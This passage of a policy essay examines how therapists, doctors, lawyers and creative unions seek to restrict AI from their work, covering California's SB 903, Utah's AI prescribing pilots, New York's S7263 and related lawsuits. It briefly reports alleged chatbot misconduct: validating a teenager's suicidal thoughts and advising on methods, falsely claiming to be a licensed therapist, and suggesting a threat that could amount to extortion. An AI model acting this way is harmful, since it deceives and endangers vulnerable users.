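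These states acted before anyone could know the effects of the first laws. When California considered a similar bill, the state's medical board asked for any study of how the Illinois law had affected residents, but doubted that enough time had passed to tell. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the request among the legislature's analyses of the bill.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT are a difficult case for all these laws, because many people use them for emotional support even though their makers don't sell them as therapy. The company behind Ash, an app designed for therapy, stopped serving Illinois and urged users there to write to their legislators. It argued that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument is serious, because anxious people in Illinois can still turn to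 ChatGPT after losing access to Ash.

### California's SB 903

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026. The state associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill, as did the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Padilla said that AI was "not fit to take over the jobs of human therapists" because it lacked empathy, lived experience and ethical judgement.

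The final bill had five main parts:

- Nobody could offer or advertise psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, meaning one that converses like a person and can keep up a relationship over time.
- A licensed professional had to review and approve AI's work before it could diagnose a client, recommend treatment, detect emotions or judge how urgently someone needed care.
- An AI tool could hold therapeutic conversations without that approval only if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared it for that use and it met federal privacy rules.
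- Therapists needed a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session.
- Employers who required therapists to use AI were responsible for its lawful use, and a therapist could not be disciplined for a fault in the software that they could not control.

The bill's June text exempted any tool that the FDA had cleared, but legislators deleted this exemption in July because it made the narrower exemption for conversation pointless. They also replaced several outright bans with a requirement for professional approval, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' second *Bill Analysis* (2026).

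The professional associations argued that chatbots work from statistical patterns and cannot reliably recognise a crisis or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians notice. They also pointed out that a client can complain about a licensed therapist to a state board, which can take away the therapist's licence, but no board has that power over a chatbot. The union was also concerned about employers. One of its members, a therapist at the health company Kaiser Permanente, said that AI was already recommending the wrong type of treatment for patients, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*.

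About 50 organisations registered their support. Eleven were unions or labour councils, and many others were clinics and charities that employ therapists. The supporters also included the state parent-teacher association, Mental Health America of California and Oakland Privacy, none of which earns its income by providing therapy.

The seven registered opponents included the technology association TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the telehealth company Teladoc, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The health professions were therefore divided. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), the doctors and hospitals said that California's licensing laws already prohibited psychotherapy by AI, so the bill would mainly restrict tools that help direct patients to the right care.

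The doctors had some legal support. California's attorney general had advised in January 2025 that only humans can hold a medical licence and that doctors may not delegate the practice of medicine to AI. But legislative staff were unsure whether older laws on professional titles applied to software, and California had passed a law in 2025 to stop AI systems from implying that they were licensed. It was also unclear who would enforce SB 903. If a chatbot gave therapy without claiming to be a particular kind of therapist, four boards might have had jurisdiction.

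The Board of Behavioral Sciences had received only a few complaints about AI in the previous year. The three it described all concerned therapists: one used AI for notes after the client had refused, one accidentally pasted a client's details into an AI tool, and one used AI to guide a session. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that chatbots are harmless, because someone harmed by a chatbot may not think to complain to a board for therapists. The three cases do suggest that the bill's provisions on consent and privacy addressed problems clients had actually faced.

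The rule on screening caused the most practical difficulty. Clinics often measure depression with a nine-question questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Under the final bill, AI could ask the questions, add up the score and send it to a therapist. But even if the score was 22, which indicates severe depression, AI could not use it to move the client to the front of the queue until a professional approved. The rule would have prevented software from wrongly sending someone to the back of the queue, but it would also have delayed some people who needed help quickly.

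The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate approved the final version by 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. He called it "overly broad", objected that routine screening decisions would need direct approval, and said that its definition of psychotherapy services would cover general-purpose AI systems not built for therapy. He invited the legislature to try again the following year.

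Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one since 1979. A legislator could please the therapists by voting for the bill and leave the governor to deal with the hospitals. The result fits Peltzman's view that politicians also weigh the losers' interests. But the organised losers here were other health providers and technology companies, and patients waiting for care had little part in the debate.

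Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an algorithm. He objected that it would have made the state's labour commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. He did not reject the principle behind the bill, and he signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' judgement when software advises them. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) contrasts the two decisions. Bihorac points out that the law now leaves judgement with the clinician but does not settle what happens to a clinician who resists a system their employer has bought.

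### What the trials show

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In results published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among those with depression, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety also improved more with the chatbot.

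That is a substantial benefit, but the comparison was with waiting, not with a therapist. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times out of concern for a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. A commercial product without such staff might do worse.

The sponsors of SB 903 listed Therabot among the names companies were using to offer "AI Therapists". Under the bill, evidence like Heinz's would not have been enough to sell Therabot as therapy. Its maker would have needed FDA clearance and would have had to show that Therabot was not a companion chatbot. A chatbot that talks like a person and remembers its users could easily count as one.

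A two-week trial from 2017 gave 70 students either the chatbot Woebot or an electronic book about depression. Only depression fell more with Woebot than with the book. Anxiety fell in both groups, though the Assembly committee's analysis credits Woebot with lowering it as well as depression. Woebot chose from answers that people had written in advance, so the result is weak evidence about systems that compose their own.

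In a trial published in 2025, Liana Spytska compared a chatbot with therapists more directly. The participants were 104 Ukrainian women with anxiety disorders who lived in a war zone. Half used the chatbot and half saw a therapist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot and 45 to 50 per cent with the therapist. If the result holds elsewhere, people who can see a therapist that often probably should, though a chatbot may still help those who can't.

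Many people cannot get care from a human therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to Padilla's office, and nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to care such as cost, stigma or scarcity. The shortage makes the therapists' argument about jobs less pressing for now, because a chatbot that serves people on a waiting list takes little work from therapists. Chatbots could still lower therapists' fees or give insurers a reason to stop paying for human care. The shortage also makes a ban more harmful, since many of the people affected would get no care without a chatbot.

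### The evidence of harm

The most serious known cases involve chatbots that nobody had tested as therapy. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him advice on methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still pending in July 2026.

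Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of using Character.ai intensely, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that one chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of an autistic Texas teenager alleged that a character presented as a psychologist encouraged his resentment of them before he became violent.

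Lawsuits contain one side's allegations and cannot show how common such harm is. But many vulnerable people use these products. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people a week. Most of them would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure harm that it caused. With so many such conversations, though, even a small rate of bad answers could affect many people.

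In a study published in 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested how chatbots answered prompts that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions and other serious symptoms. The chatbots answered appropriately less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a group of human therapists. Those models are out of date, and newer ones may do much better. The Therabot trial doesn't settle whether chatbots are safe either, because it was too small to detect rare harms. Even if none of its 106 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been nearly 3 in 100.

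A ban on AI therapy would address the chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist in the Setzer case, but so would a law like Tennessee's. It would do less about the allegations in the Raine case, which involve a general chatbot that Raine first used for schoolwork. Other rules cover such chatbots directly. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, adds independent child-safety audits and lets harmed children or their parents sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). None of these duties requires a therapist to be present, and parents campaigned for chatbot rules for reasons unrelated to therapists' incomes.

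In one survey, more than 90 per cent of the psychiatrists and counsellors who responded feared that companion chatbots would increase social withdrawal or worsen delusions and self-harm. Their opinion deserves attention because they treat the people most at risk, but they are more likely to see people whom chatbots failed than people whom chatbots helped, and some have an income to protect.

### What the American Medical Association wants

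The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. By contrast, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025 would have let an AI system qualify to prescribe drugs if the FDA had approved it and the state had authorised it.

The American Medical Association (AMA) supports AI that works under a physician's oversight. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies a tool that helps a doctor. Under its 2023 principles, the more harm a mistake could do, the earlier a physician should apply clinical judgement. The AMA also says that companies whose AI works autonomously should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance.

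This position suits doctors' interests. Software that writes notes or suggests a diagnosis saves doctors time, so they can see more patients. In AMA surveys, the share of physicians using AI rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024. An AI system with its own licence could take patients away from doctors. The AMA's policy accepts the first kind of AI but not the second, much as Uber accepts driverless cars that come through its own app.

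Doctors have also restricted how insurers use AI. In 2024 the California Medical Association sponsored a state law that stops insurers from letting an algorithm decide to deny care. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide whether treatment is medically necessary. When insurers refuse to pay, the doctors who treat patients lose income and patients lose as well, so the two groups' interests largely match on this issue.

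The safety case for physician oversight depends on whether physicians improve the result. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors apparently did not make good use of its answers. If that also happens in clinics, a rule that gives doctors the final decision could make some diagnoses worse.

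Written cases, however, leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already collected the symptoms and put them in order. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens without that help by asking nearly 1,300 members of the public to work through medical scenarios. The AI models identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used other sources, such as a search engine. Users often left out important facts or misunderstood the reply.

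A doctor who knows what to ask may therefore add a great deal even when the software reasons better. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and a newer system may ask better questions. The studies still show why a regulator should test the whole service with real patients instead of relying on a model's exam score.

The AMA has not opposed all autonomous medical AI. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87 per cent of those with significant disease and correctly cleared about 91 per cent of the others. The AMA, which maintains the billing codes for American medicine, then created a code that lets clinics charge for such examinations. The system does only this narrow task and refers patients who test positive to an eye doctor,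 so it probably creates more work for specialists than it takes away.

### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work that the law reserves for doctors. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox. The office can agree to relax particular rules for a company during a supervised, temporary trial in exchange for safeguards and reports. Without such an agreement, a company whose AI issued prescriptions would risk prosecution for unauthorised practice of medicine.

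In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. The patient answers questions online, and the system either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. The list excludes painkillers with a risk of addiction, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may renew that class without review. Each renewal costs the patient $4.

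Doctronic supported its case with its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI agreed with the doctor on the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent of them and on the main diagnosis in 81 per cent. The patients had new complaints such as infections. Renewing a blood-pressure drug for years is a different task, because the danger is a slow change that nobody notices.

The second company, Nolla Health, began its pilot on 5 October 2026. Its AI can issue new prescriptions for acne, not just renewals, without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which excludes isotretinoin,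 an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious error for 1 patient in 100, reviewers would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing none in 500. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, they would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting damage, but the same stages would be too short for a blood thinner, because a single mistake with one can kill.

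Members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote a letter asking the state to halt AI prescribing. There is a good medical argument for caution even with renewals, because a renewal request gives a doctor the chance to notice that a patient has become pregnant, has weaker kidneys or has started a drug that interacts with the old one. A patient filling in a form may not know that these changes matter. The system can include questions about them, but it relies on the patient's answers, and the Oxford study shows how much people can leave out.

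On the other side, many patients run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment, and stopping a blood-pressure drug is dangerous too. A halt would also prevent the state from learning which risk is greater. AI renewals should be compared with ordinary ones, which a busy doctor may approve in seconds. A pilot could do this by tracking hospital visits and missed doses in both groups of patients.

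Most medical board members are practising doctors, so they have an interest as well as expertise. In a related case in 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that a board run by members of a profession can be liable under competition law unless the state actively supervises it. North Carolina's dental board, controlled by dentists, had sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists sold at higher prices. The Utah letter, by contrast, was a request that the state was free to refuse. That is a sensible division of roles, because the state can hear the doctors' evidence without giving them the final decision about a rival.

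### Proof of safety or reserved work

Some of these rules set out what a company must prove before its AI can work without a professional, while others reserve the work for people no matter how strong the evidence is.

| Rule or policy | What would let AI do the work without a professional's approval? |
|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Only a change in the law |
| Tennessee's law | The company must not present the AI as a professional |
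| SB 903 (vetoed) | FDA clearance, but only for therapeutic conversation |
| California's AB 1979 | Only a change in the law, for work reserved for licensed clinicians |
| AMA policy on licensing | Nothing, since an AI system could never hold a physician's licence |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | A clinical trial with good results |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | Good results at each stage of review |

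Requiring a professional to check and approve everything can amount to a ban. Suppose a therapist supervises 200 chatbot users who each receive 20 messages a day. Reading those 4,000 messages at 15 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. The clinic would have to serve far fewer people, and the chatbot would save it little money. Checking a sample, plus every conversation the software flags as dangerous, would catch fewer errors but keep the service affordable.

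Therapists have some arguments for reserving therapy for licensed people that do not depend on test results. One is that a licensed therapist must keep a client's secrets and in many situations must report a threat of violence or the abuse of a child. Another is that some people value being understood by another person and may feel deceived by an imitation. This second argument supports telling clients clearly what they are talking to, but it gives less reason to forbid the service to adults who know it is a machine and prefer it, as some do because they feel less judged.

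A 2025 Utah law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, limits advertising in conversations and restricts the sale of users' health information. It gives some legal protection to companies that adopt and follow a detailed safety policy, including testing and the involvement of licensed therapists. A New York bill, S7263, would make chatbot owners liable when their chatbots give advice reserved for several licensed professions.

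Software updates make it harder to prove that a chatbot is safe. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times a year, and the new version may fail where the old one was safe. A state could require companies to repeat the important tests after each major change, which would be expensive but would still be a demand for proof.

The cost of proving safety can keep useful products off the market. In 2025, Woebot's maker closed its consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people. It cited the difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements and competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did not have to meet them because their makers did not claim to treat illness. The company had run a trial, and the closure left many potential users with only untested products. A rule that requires proof of safety protects patients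 better if it also covers the general chatbots they are likely to use instead, or if the state helps pay for the trials.

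## Are lawyers keeping AI out of legal advice?

Lawyers have the same advantage as therapists and doctors, since every American state already reserves legal practice for licensed lawyers. So far they have not used it to keep chatbots away from the public. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of court filings by people representing themselves. Bar associations, the lawyers' professional bodies, have paid more attention to how their members use AI.

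### How unauthorised-practice law works

State legislatures and supreme courts write the rules on who may practise law, so the rules differ from state to state. The enforcer may be the state bar, the attorney general, a local prosecutor or a committee that the supreme court appoints. Judges can fine offenders, order them to stop and, in some cases, jail them.

In general, anyone may give legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. A website can explain that tenants have a deadline for answering an eviction claim, while someone who reads a tenant's papers, chooses her defence and writes her answer is practising law. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), the test usually depends on the work rather than the medium. It can therefore apply to a chatbot without a new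 statute.

Courts have applied the ban on practicing law without a license to software before. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and other documents, amounted to the practice of law. The Texas legislature then exempted software that carries a clear notice that it does not replace a lawyer.

The wording of older statutes may still matter, because many forbid a "person" to practise without a licence and a chatbot is not a person. But some states also bar corporations from practising law. Illinois did so in 1917, after companies that did legal work had begun to compete with lawyers.

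Lawyers clearly stand to gain from these rules. Research cited by Escher and colleagues found that lawyers file more enforcement complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious injury to consumers in a given year. These findings may understate the harm, since an immigrant at risk of deportation because of bad advice is unlikely to complain to the authorities.

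### What New York's S7263 would do

New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced bill S7263 in April 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be an offence if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill covered law and 13 groups of health and technical professions, including medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and architecture, but not accountancy.

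Under that text, a company could have been liable if its chatbot read a tenant's lease and told her to withhold rent, even if every page carried the words "I am not a lawyer". The tenant could have sued for her losses, and also for legal costs if the breach was wilful.

A proprietor was anyone who owned, operated or deployed the chatbot, but not a developer that only licensed the technology to someone else. If a property website built its assistant on an OpenAI model, only the website would have been liable. Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, objected in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that this exempted the firms with the most control over what a chatbot writes. He gave ChatGPT as an example, but OpenAI operates ChatGPT itself and would probably have counted as its proprietor.

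Roberts had a stronger point about scope. Gonzalez presented the bill as a measure against impersonation and spoke of a chatbot that tells users it is a doctor or a lawyer (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). The bill's original text applied even if a chatbot made no such claim. The sponsor's memo gave a broader aim, that only human professionals should provide professional advice (quoted in Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*).

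In May 2026 the New York State Senate amended the bill so that it dealt mainly with impersonation.

| | April 2025 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot may not do | Give substantive advice or information reserved for licensed people | Impersonate a real or fictitious licensed professional |
| Company's knowledge | Not mentioned | Must knowingly permit it, but cannot plead ignorance that chatbots may not practise |
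| Effect of a disclaimer | Does not remove liability | Does not remove liability |
| Who is liable | "Proprietor", including government bodies | "Operator", with no mention of government bodies |
| Developers that only license the technology | Exempt | Exempt |
| Users who defeat the safeguards | No exception | Company not liable |
| Enforcement | Private lawsuits | Attorney general; penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

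The bill's first version reserved the work for people, as Illinois's therapy law does, while the amended version mainly forbids deception, as Tennessee's does. A chatbot that answered the tenant without posing as a lawyer would probably be lawful under the amended bill, though it could still break the older law on unauthorised practice.

Neither version became law. The Senate's technology committee had approved the bill 6–0 in February, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*, and its Assembly companion had 37 sponsors. But the Senate sent S7263 to its Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and lawmakers adjourned that week without passing it. The two-year session ends at the close of 2026, so a sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

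### Who wanted the bill

No bar association appears in the public record as the bill's author or sponsor. The bill seems to have grown out of worries about mental health. The sponsor's memo cited American Psychological Association warnings about chatbots posing as therapists. The first Assembly version, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), banned medical and psychological advice and did not mention lawyers. The Senate version added legal practice a month later.

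The state bar's committee on AI backed the original bill in January 2026, although the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) notes that a committee's opinion is not the association's own unless its governing bodies adopt it. The committee thought the bill covered too many professions and wanted legislators to begin where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. It pointed to the laws on AI therapy as a model, and a bar determined to protect its members' income would be unlikely to suggest starting with another profession.

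Technology companies opposed the original text. CTA's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026), from a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, warned that a chatbot might no longer be able to explain a laboratory result or summarise a clause in a lease. It also objected that people could sue without showing harm, but this is doubtful because the bill let them recover only actual damages. An official of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours new technology, called the bill "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst" in an interview with Reason (2026). The original text looks more protectionist in its effect than in what is known about its origins.

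Bars have been more active in regulating their own members. In October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which include guidance on checking AI's work, clients' consent and fees. The Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion that AI agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). This human-presence rule would protect clients from mistakes by unsupervised AI, but it would also preserve billable work and leave law firms with smaller savings to pass on.

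### How often chatbots give legal advice

Escher and colleagues tested how far chatbots already do work that courts reserve for lawyers. They collected 65 rulings from 33 courts about people accused of practising law without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote the facts of each case as a story told by the person seeking help, followed by three requests for the kind of work at issue in court.

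They put these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Six were the free and top paid models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and anyone can download the other 17. Each model received each conversation three times with the user's location and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses. Another AI model judged each response against the reasoning in the original case.

The chatbots gave legal advice in 58.4 per cent of responses. The rate ranged from 20.3 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5 per cent for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave more advice than older ones. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 35.6 percentage points higher than that for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed an instruction to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. But Haiku was the free model and Fable the top paid one, so the policy change may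 not explain the whole difference.

Chatbots referred users to a lawyer or other legal help in 81 per cent of responses. Escher and colleagues concluded that referrals were becoming rarer, but the evidence is weak because a trend at least that steep would appear by chance about 8 times in 100. The evidence that referrals fall within a conversation is stronger, since 22 of the 23 models made them less often in the second reply than in the first.

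The 58.4 per cent figure measures how often chatbots did legally reserved work, so even flawless advice can count as a violation. It is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers wrote the requests to draw out such work. The AI judge agreed with the two human annotators less than they agreed with each other.

Four lawyers each read ten conversations to assess quality and found that chatbots often failed to ask for important facts. After a car accident, for instance, some did not ask about neurological injuries, which clients tend to overlook when they have broken bones. Chatbots told homeowners how to stop a foreclosure sale without asking whether they could afford to keep the house. One advised a user to threaten an insurer with an official complaint, which a lawyer may not do and which could count as extortion.

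These are serious faults, but the panel had only four lawyers, recruited partly through the researchers' personal contacts. The lawyers also did not compare the chatbots with human lawyers or with having no help.

### Legal action against AI services

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, accusing it of practising law without a licence, among other wrongs. Nippon says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in 2024 and that her lawyer later told her she could not reopen it. She allegedly showed his letters to ChatGPT, dismissed him and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 court filings, one of which contained an invented citation.

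OpenAI replies that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool, not a person. Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. As Kalish notes, Nippon relied on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 law on corporations looks like a better fit. The case was still pending in October. The leading test of unauthorised-practice law against a chatbot was thus brought by a company that had to answer the filings, not by a bar association.

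The Federal Trade Commission instead challenged the advertising of DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer. In an order made final in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming such performance without evidence. The settlement left the company free to sell its service.

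In Germany, Hamburg's bar association sued the publisher Wolters Kluwer over Smartlaw, an online service that built contracts from a customer's answers to set questions. A court in Cologne banned the service in 2019, but the bar association lost on appeal, and in 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Smartlaw was lawful. The judges compared it to a book of forms because it followed fixed rules and did not examine an individual case. That reasoning may not apply to a chatbot that reads a customer's own documents.

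### Restriction or access

The best-known argument for restricting AI legal advice is that chatbots invent citations. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed 2,199 court cases involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. But many of the offenders are lawyers, and keeping chatbots from the public would not stop them. Courts can already fine anyone who files a false citation, and software can check whether a case exists.

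Lack of accountability is a better argument for restricting legal advice from AI. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets, can lose the licence to practise and can be sued for malpractice. Someone who tells a chatbot about an expired visa has none of these protections, and the harm from a missed immigration deadline may be impossible to undo.

However, most people with legal problems do not have the option of using a lawyer instead of a chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems.

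The real rates are unknown, but suppose for illustration that people take the right legal step 95 per cent of the time with a lawyer, 80 per cent with a chatbot and 50 per cent with no help. If a ban sent one chatbot user in ten to a lawyer and left the rest with no help, the share of these users taking the right step would fall from 80 to 54.5 per cent. The ban would raise that share only if more than two-thirds of them went to a lawyer. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court papers with AI have worse results, but those people may have had weaker cases.

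The answer could differ by area of law. A wrong form in a small debt case may cost a few hundred dollars, while a wrong immigration form can alert officials to someone they might deport.

### Proposals to narrow the rules

Some court bodies want to allow more AI legal services. The National Center for State Courts published a white paper in 2025 on modernising unauthorised-practice rules so that AI can improve access to justice. Escher and colleagues list it among proposals that would make exemption from those rules depend on certification or vetting. Utah's supreme court had gone further in 2020 by opening a regulatory sandbox in which companies and software could provide legal services under supervision.

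Certification would be a kind of performance standard, and its value would depend on the test. A chatbot that passes the bar exam, where the questions supply all the facts, may still fail to ask a client about an old arrest. A useful test would give the chatbot incomplete facts and check whether it asks for the rest.

England shows that there are ways other than restriction to make someone accountable. Anyone there may give legal advice, and the law reserves only certain work, such as conducting a lawsuit. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a firm whose software helps businesses recover small debts. Clients approve each step, the software may not propose case law, and named solicitors are responsible for its work.

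### The antitrust limit on professional boards

American competition law also limits what lawyers can do on their own authority. It normally exempts acts of a state, and professional boards long assumed that the exemption covered them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the teeth-whitening case, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the exemption did not cover the dental board, because six of its eight members were practising dentists and no state official had reviewed the board's letters to the dentists' competitors.

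A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can now claim the exemption only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises the board. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the same market.

The ruling soon affected lawyers. In 2015 LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, filed an antitrust suit against the North Carolina State Bar, and the two sides settled within months. The next year the state legislature exempted such websites from its definition of legal practice, provided, among other conditions, that a lawyer reviews every template and the website doesn't disclaim liability.

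Professional control remains a concern even with this limit. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who has studied licensing boards, argued in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that board members know their profession well but not the effects of regulation. In her view, this makes them slow to accept new technology.

A bar committee of practising lawyers that ordered an AI company to stop giving legal advice would risk violating competition law unless a court or another state body supervised the decision. A state supreme court or legislature that imposed the same ban itself would be exempt. Lobbying is also generally exempt, so lawyers who want to keep chatbots from giving legal advice would take less legal risk by asking for a statute.

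## What have writers, actors, publishers and dockworkers obtained?

Writers, actors and dockworkers, unlike lawyers and doctors, have no laws that reserve their work for licensed people, so they restrict new technology by withholding something a company needs. Dockworkers can refuse to unload ships, authors own the copyright in their books, and actors in many states can object if a company uses their face or voice commercially. Most of these groups have eventually sold their permission, as American musicians did in the 1940s.

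### The recording ban of 1942–44

On 1 August 1942, members of the American Federation of Musicians stopped making commercial records. Radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands, so musicians who recorded were helping to eliminate their own jobs. The union's president, James Petrillo, had long argued that record companies should pay royalties.

The companies had stockpiled new recordings in the weeks before the ban. They also reissued old records and recorded popular singers with vocal groups instead of orchestras. Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All" had sold about 5,000 copies when it first came out, but the reissue reached number 2 in 1943.

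These substitutes did not last. Decca settled in September 1943 and Capitol in October. RCA Victor and Columbia did not give in until November 1944, after competitors had been making new records for a year. By then the union had defied an order from the National War Labor Board and a request from President Roosevelt.

The companies agreed to pay into a union-controlled fund, which later paid musicians to play free public concerts. Record sales kept growing, from 127 million in 1941 to 400 million in 1947. The big bands declined anyway, partly because singers had taken over their audience during the ban.

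In the 1950s, recording musicians in Los Angeles objected that payments for their work went to a fund for musicians everywhere, and in 1958 they formed a rival union.

### Hollywood's writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days that same year. Neither of the agreements that followed banned AI from films.

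The studios agreed that AI cannot count as a "writer", the law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported. AI-generated text cannot count as source material either. Without that rule, a studio could have generated a rough script, hired a writer to fix it and paid only the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios may not make writers use AI, but writers may use it with the studio's consent.

Studios have another reason to keep human writers. American courts hold that a work without a human author has no copyright, so anyone could copy a script written entirely by AI. The Supreme Court declined to review one such ruling in March 2026.

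The actors' main gain in 2023 was the right to consent to and be paid for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer's voice or appearance. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, described these protections as the first of their kind and extended them to advertising in 2025. Under the 2025 agreement, a producer can obtain consent to generate performances for future commercials only by describing them in reasonably specific terms, according to DLA Piper (2025).

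The writers' and actors' unions both renewed their film and television agreements in 2026 without a strike. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the actors' new terms, and the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* covers the writers'.

| Use of AI | 2023 agreements | 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performer that copies no identifiable actor | Studio must notify the actors' union and bargain | Studio must also expect it to add "significant additional value" |
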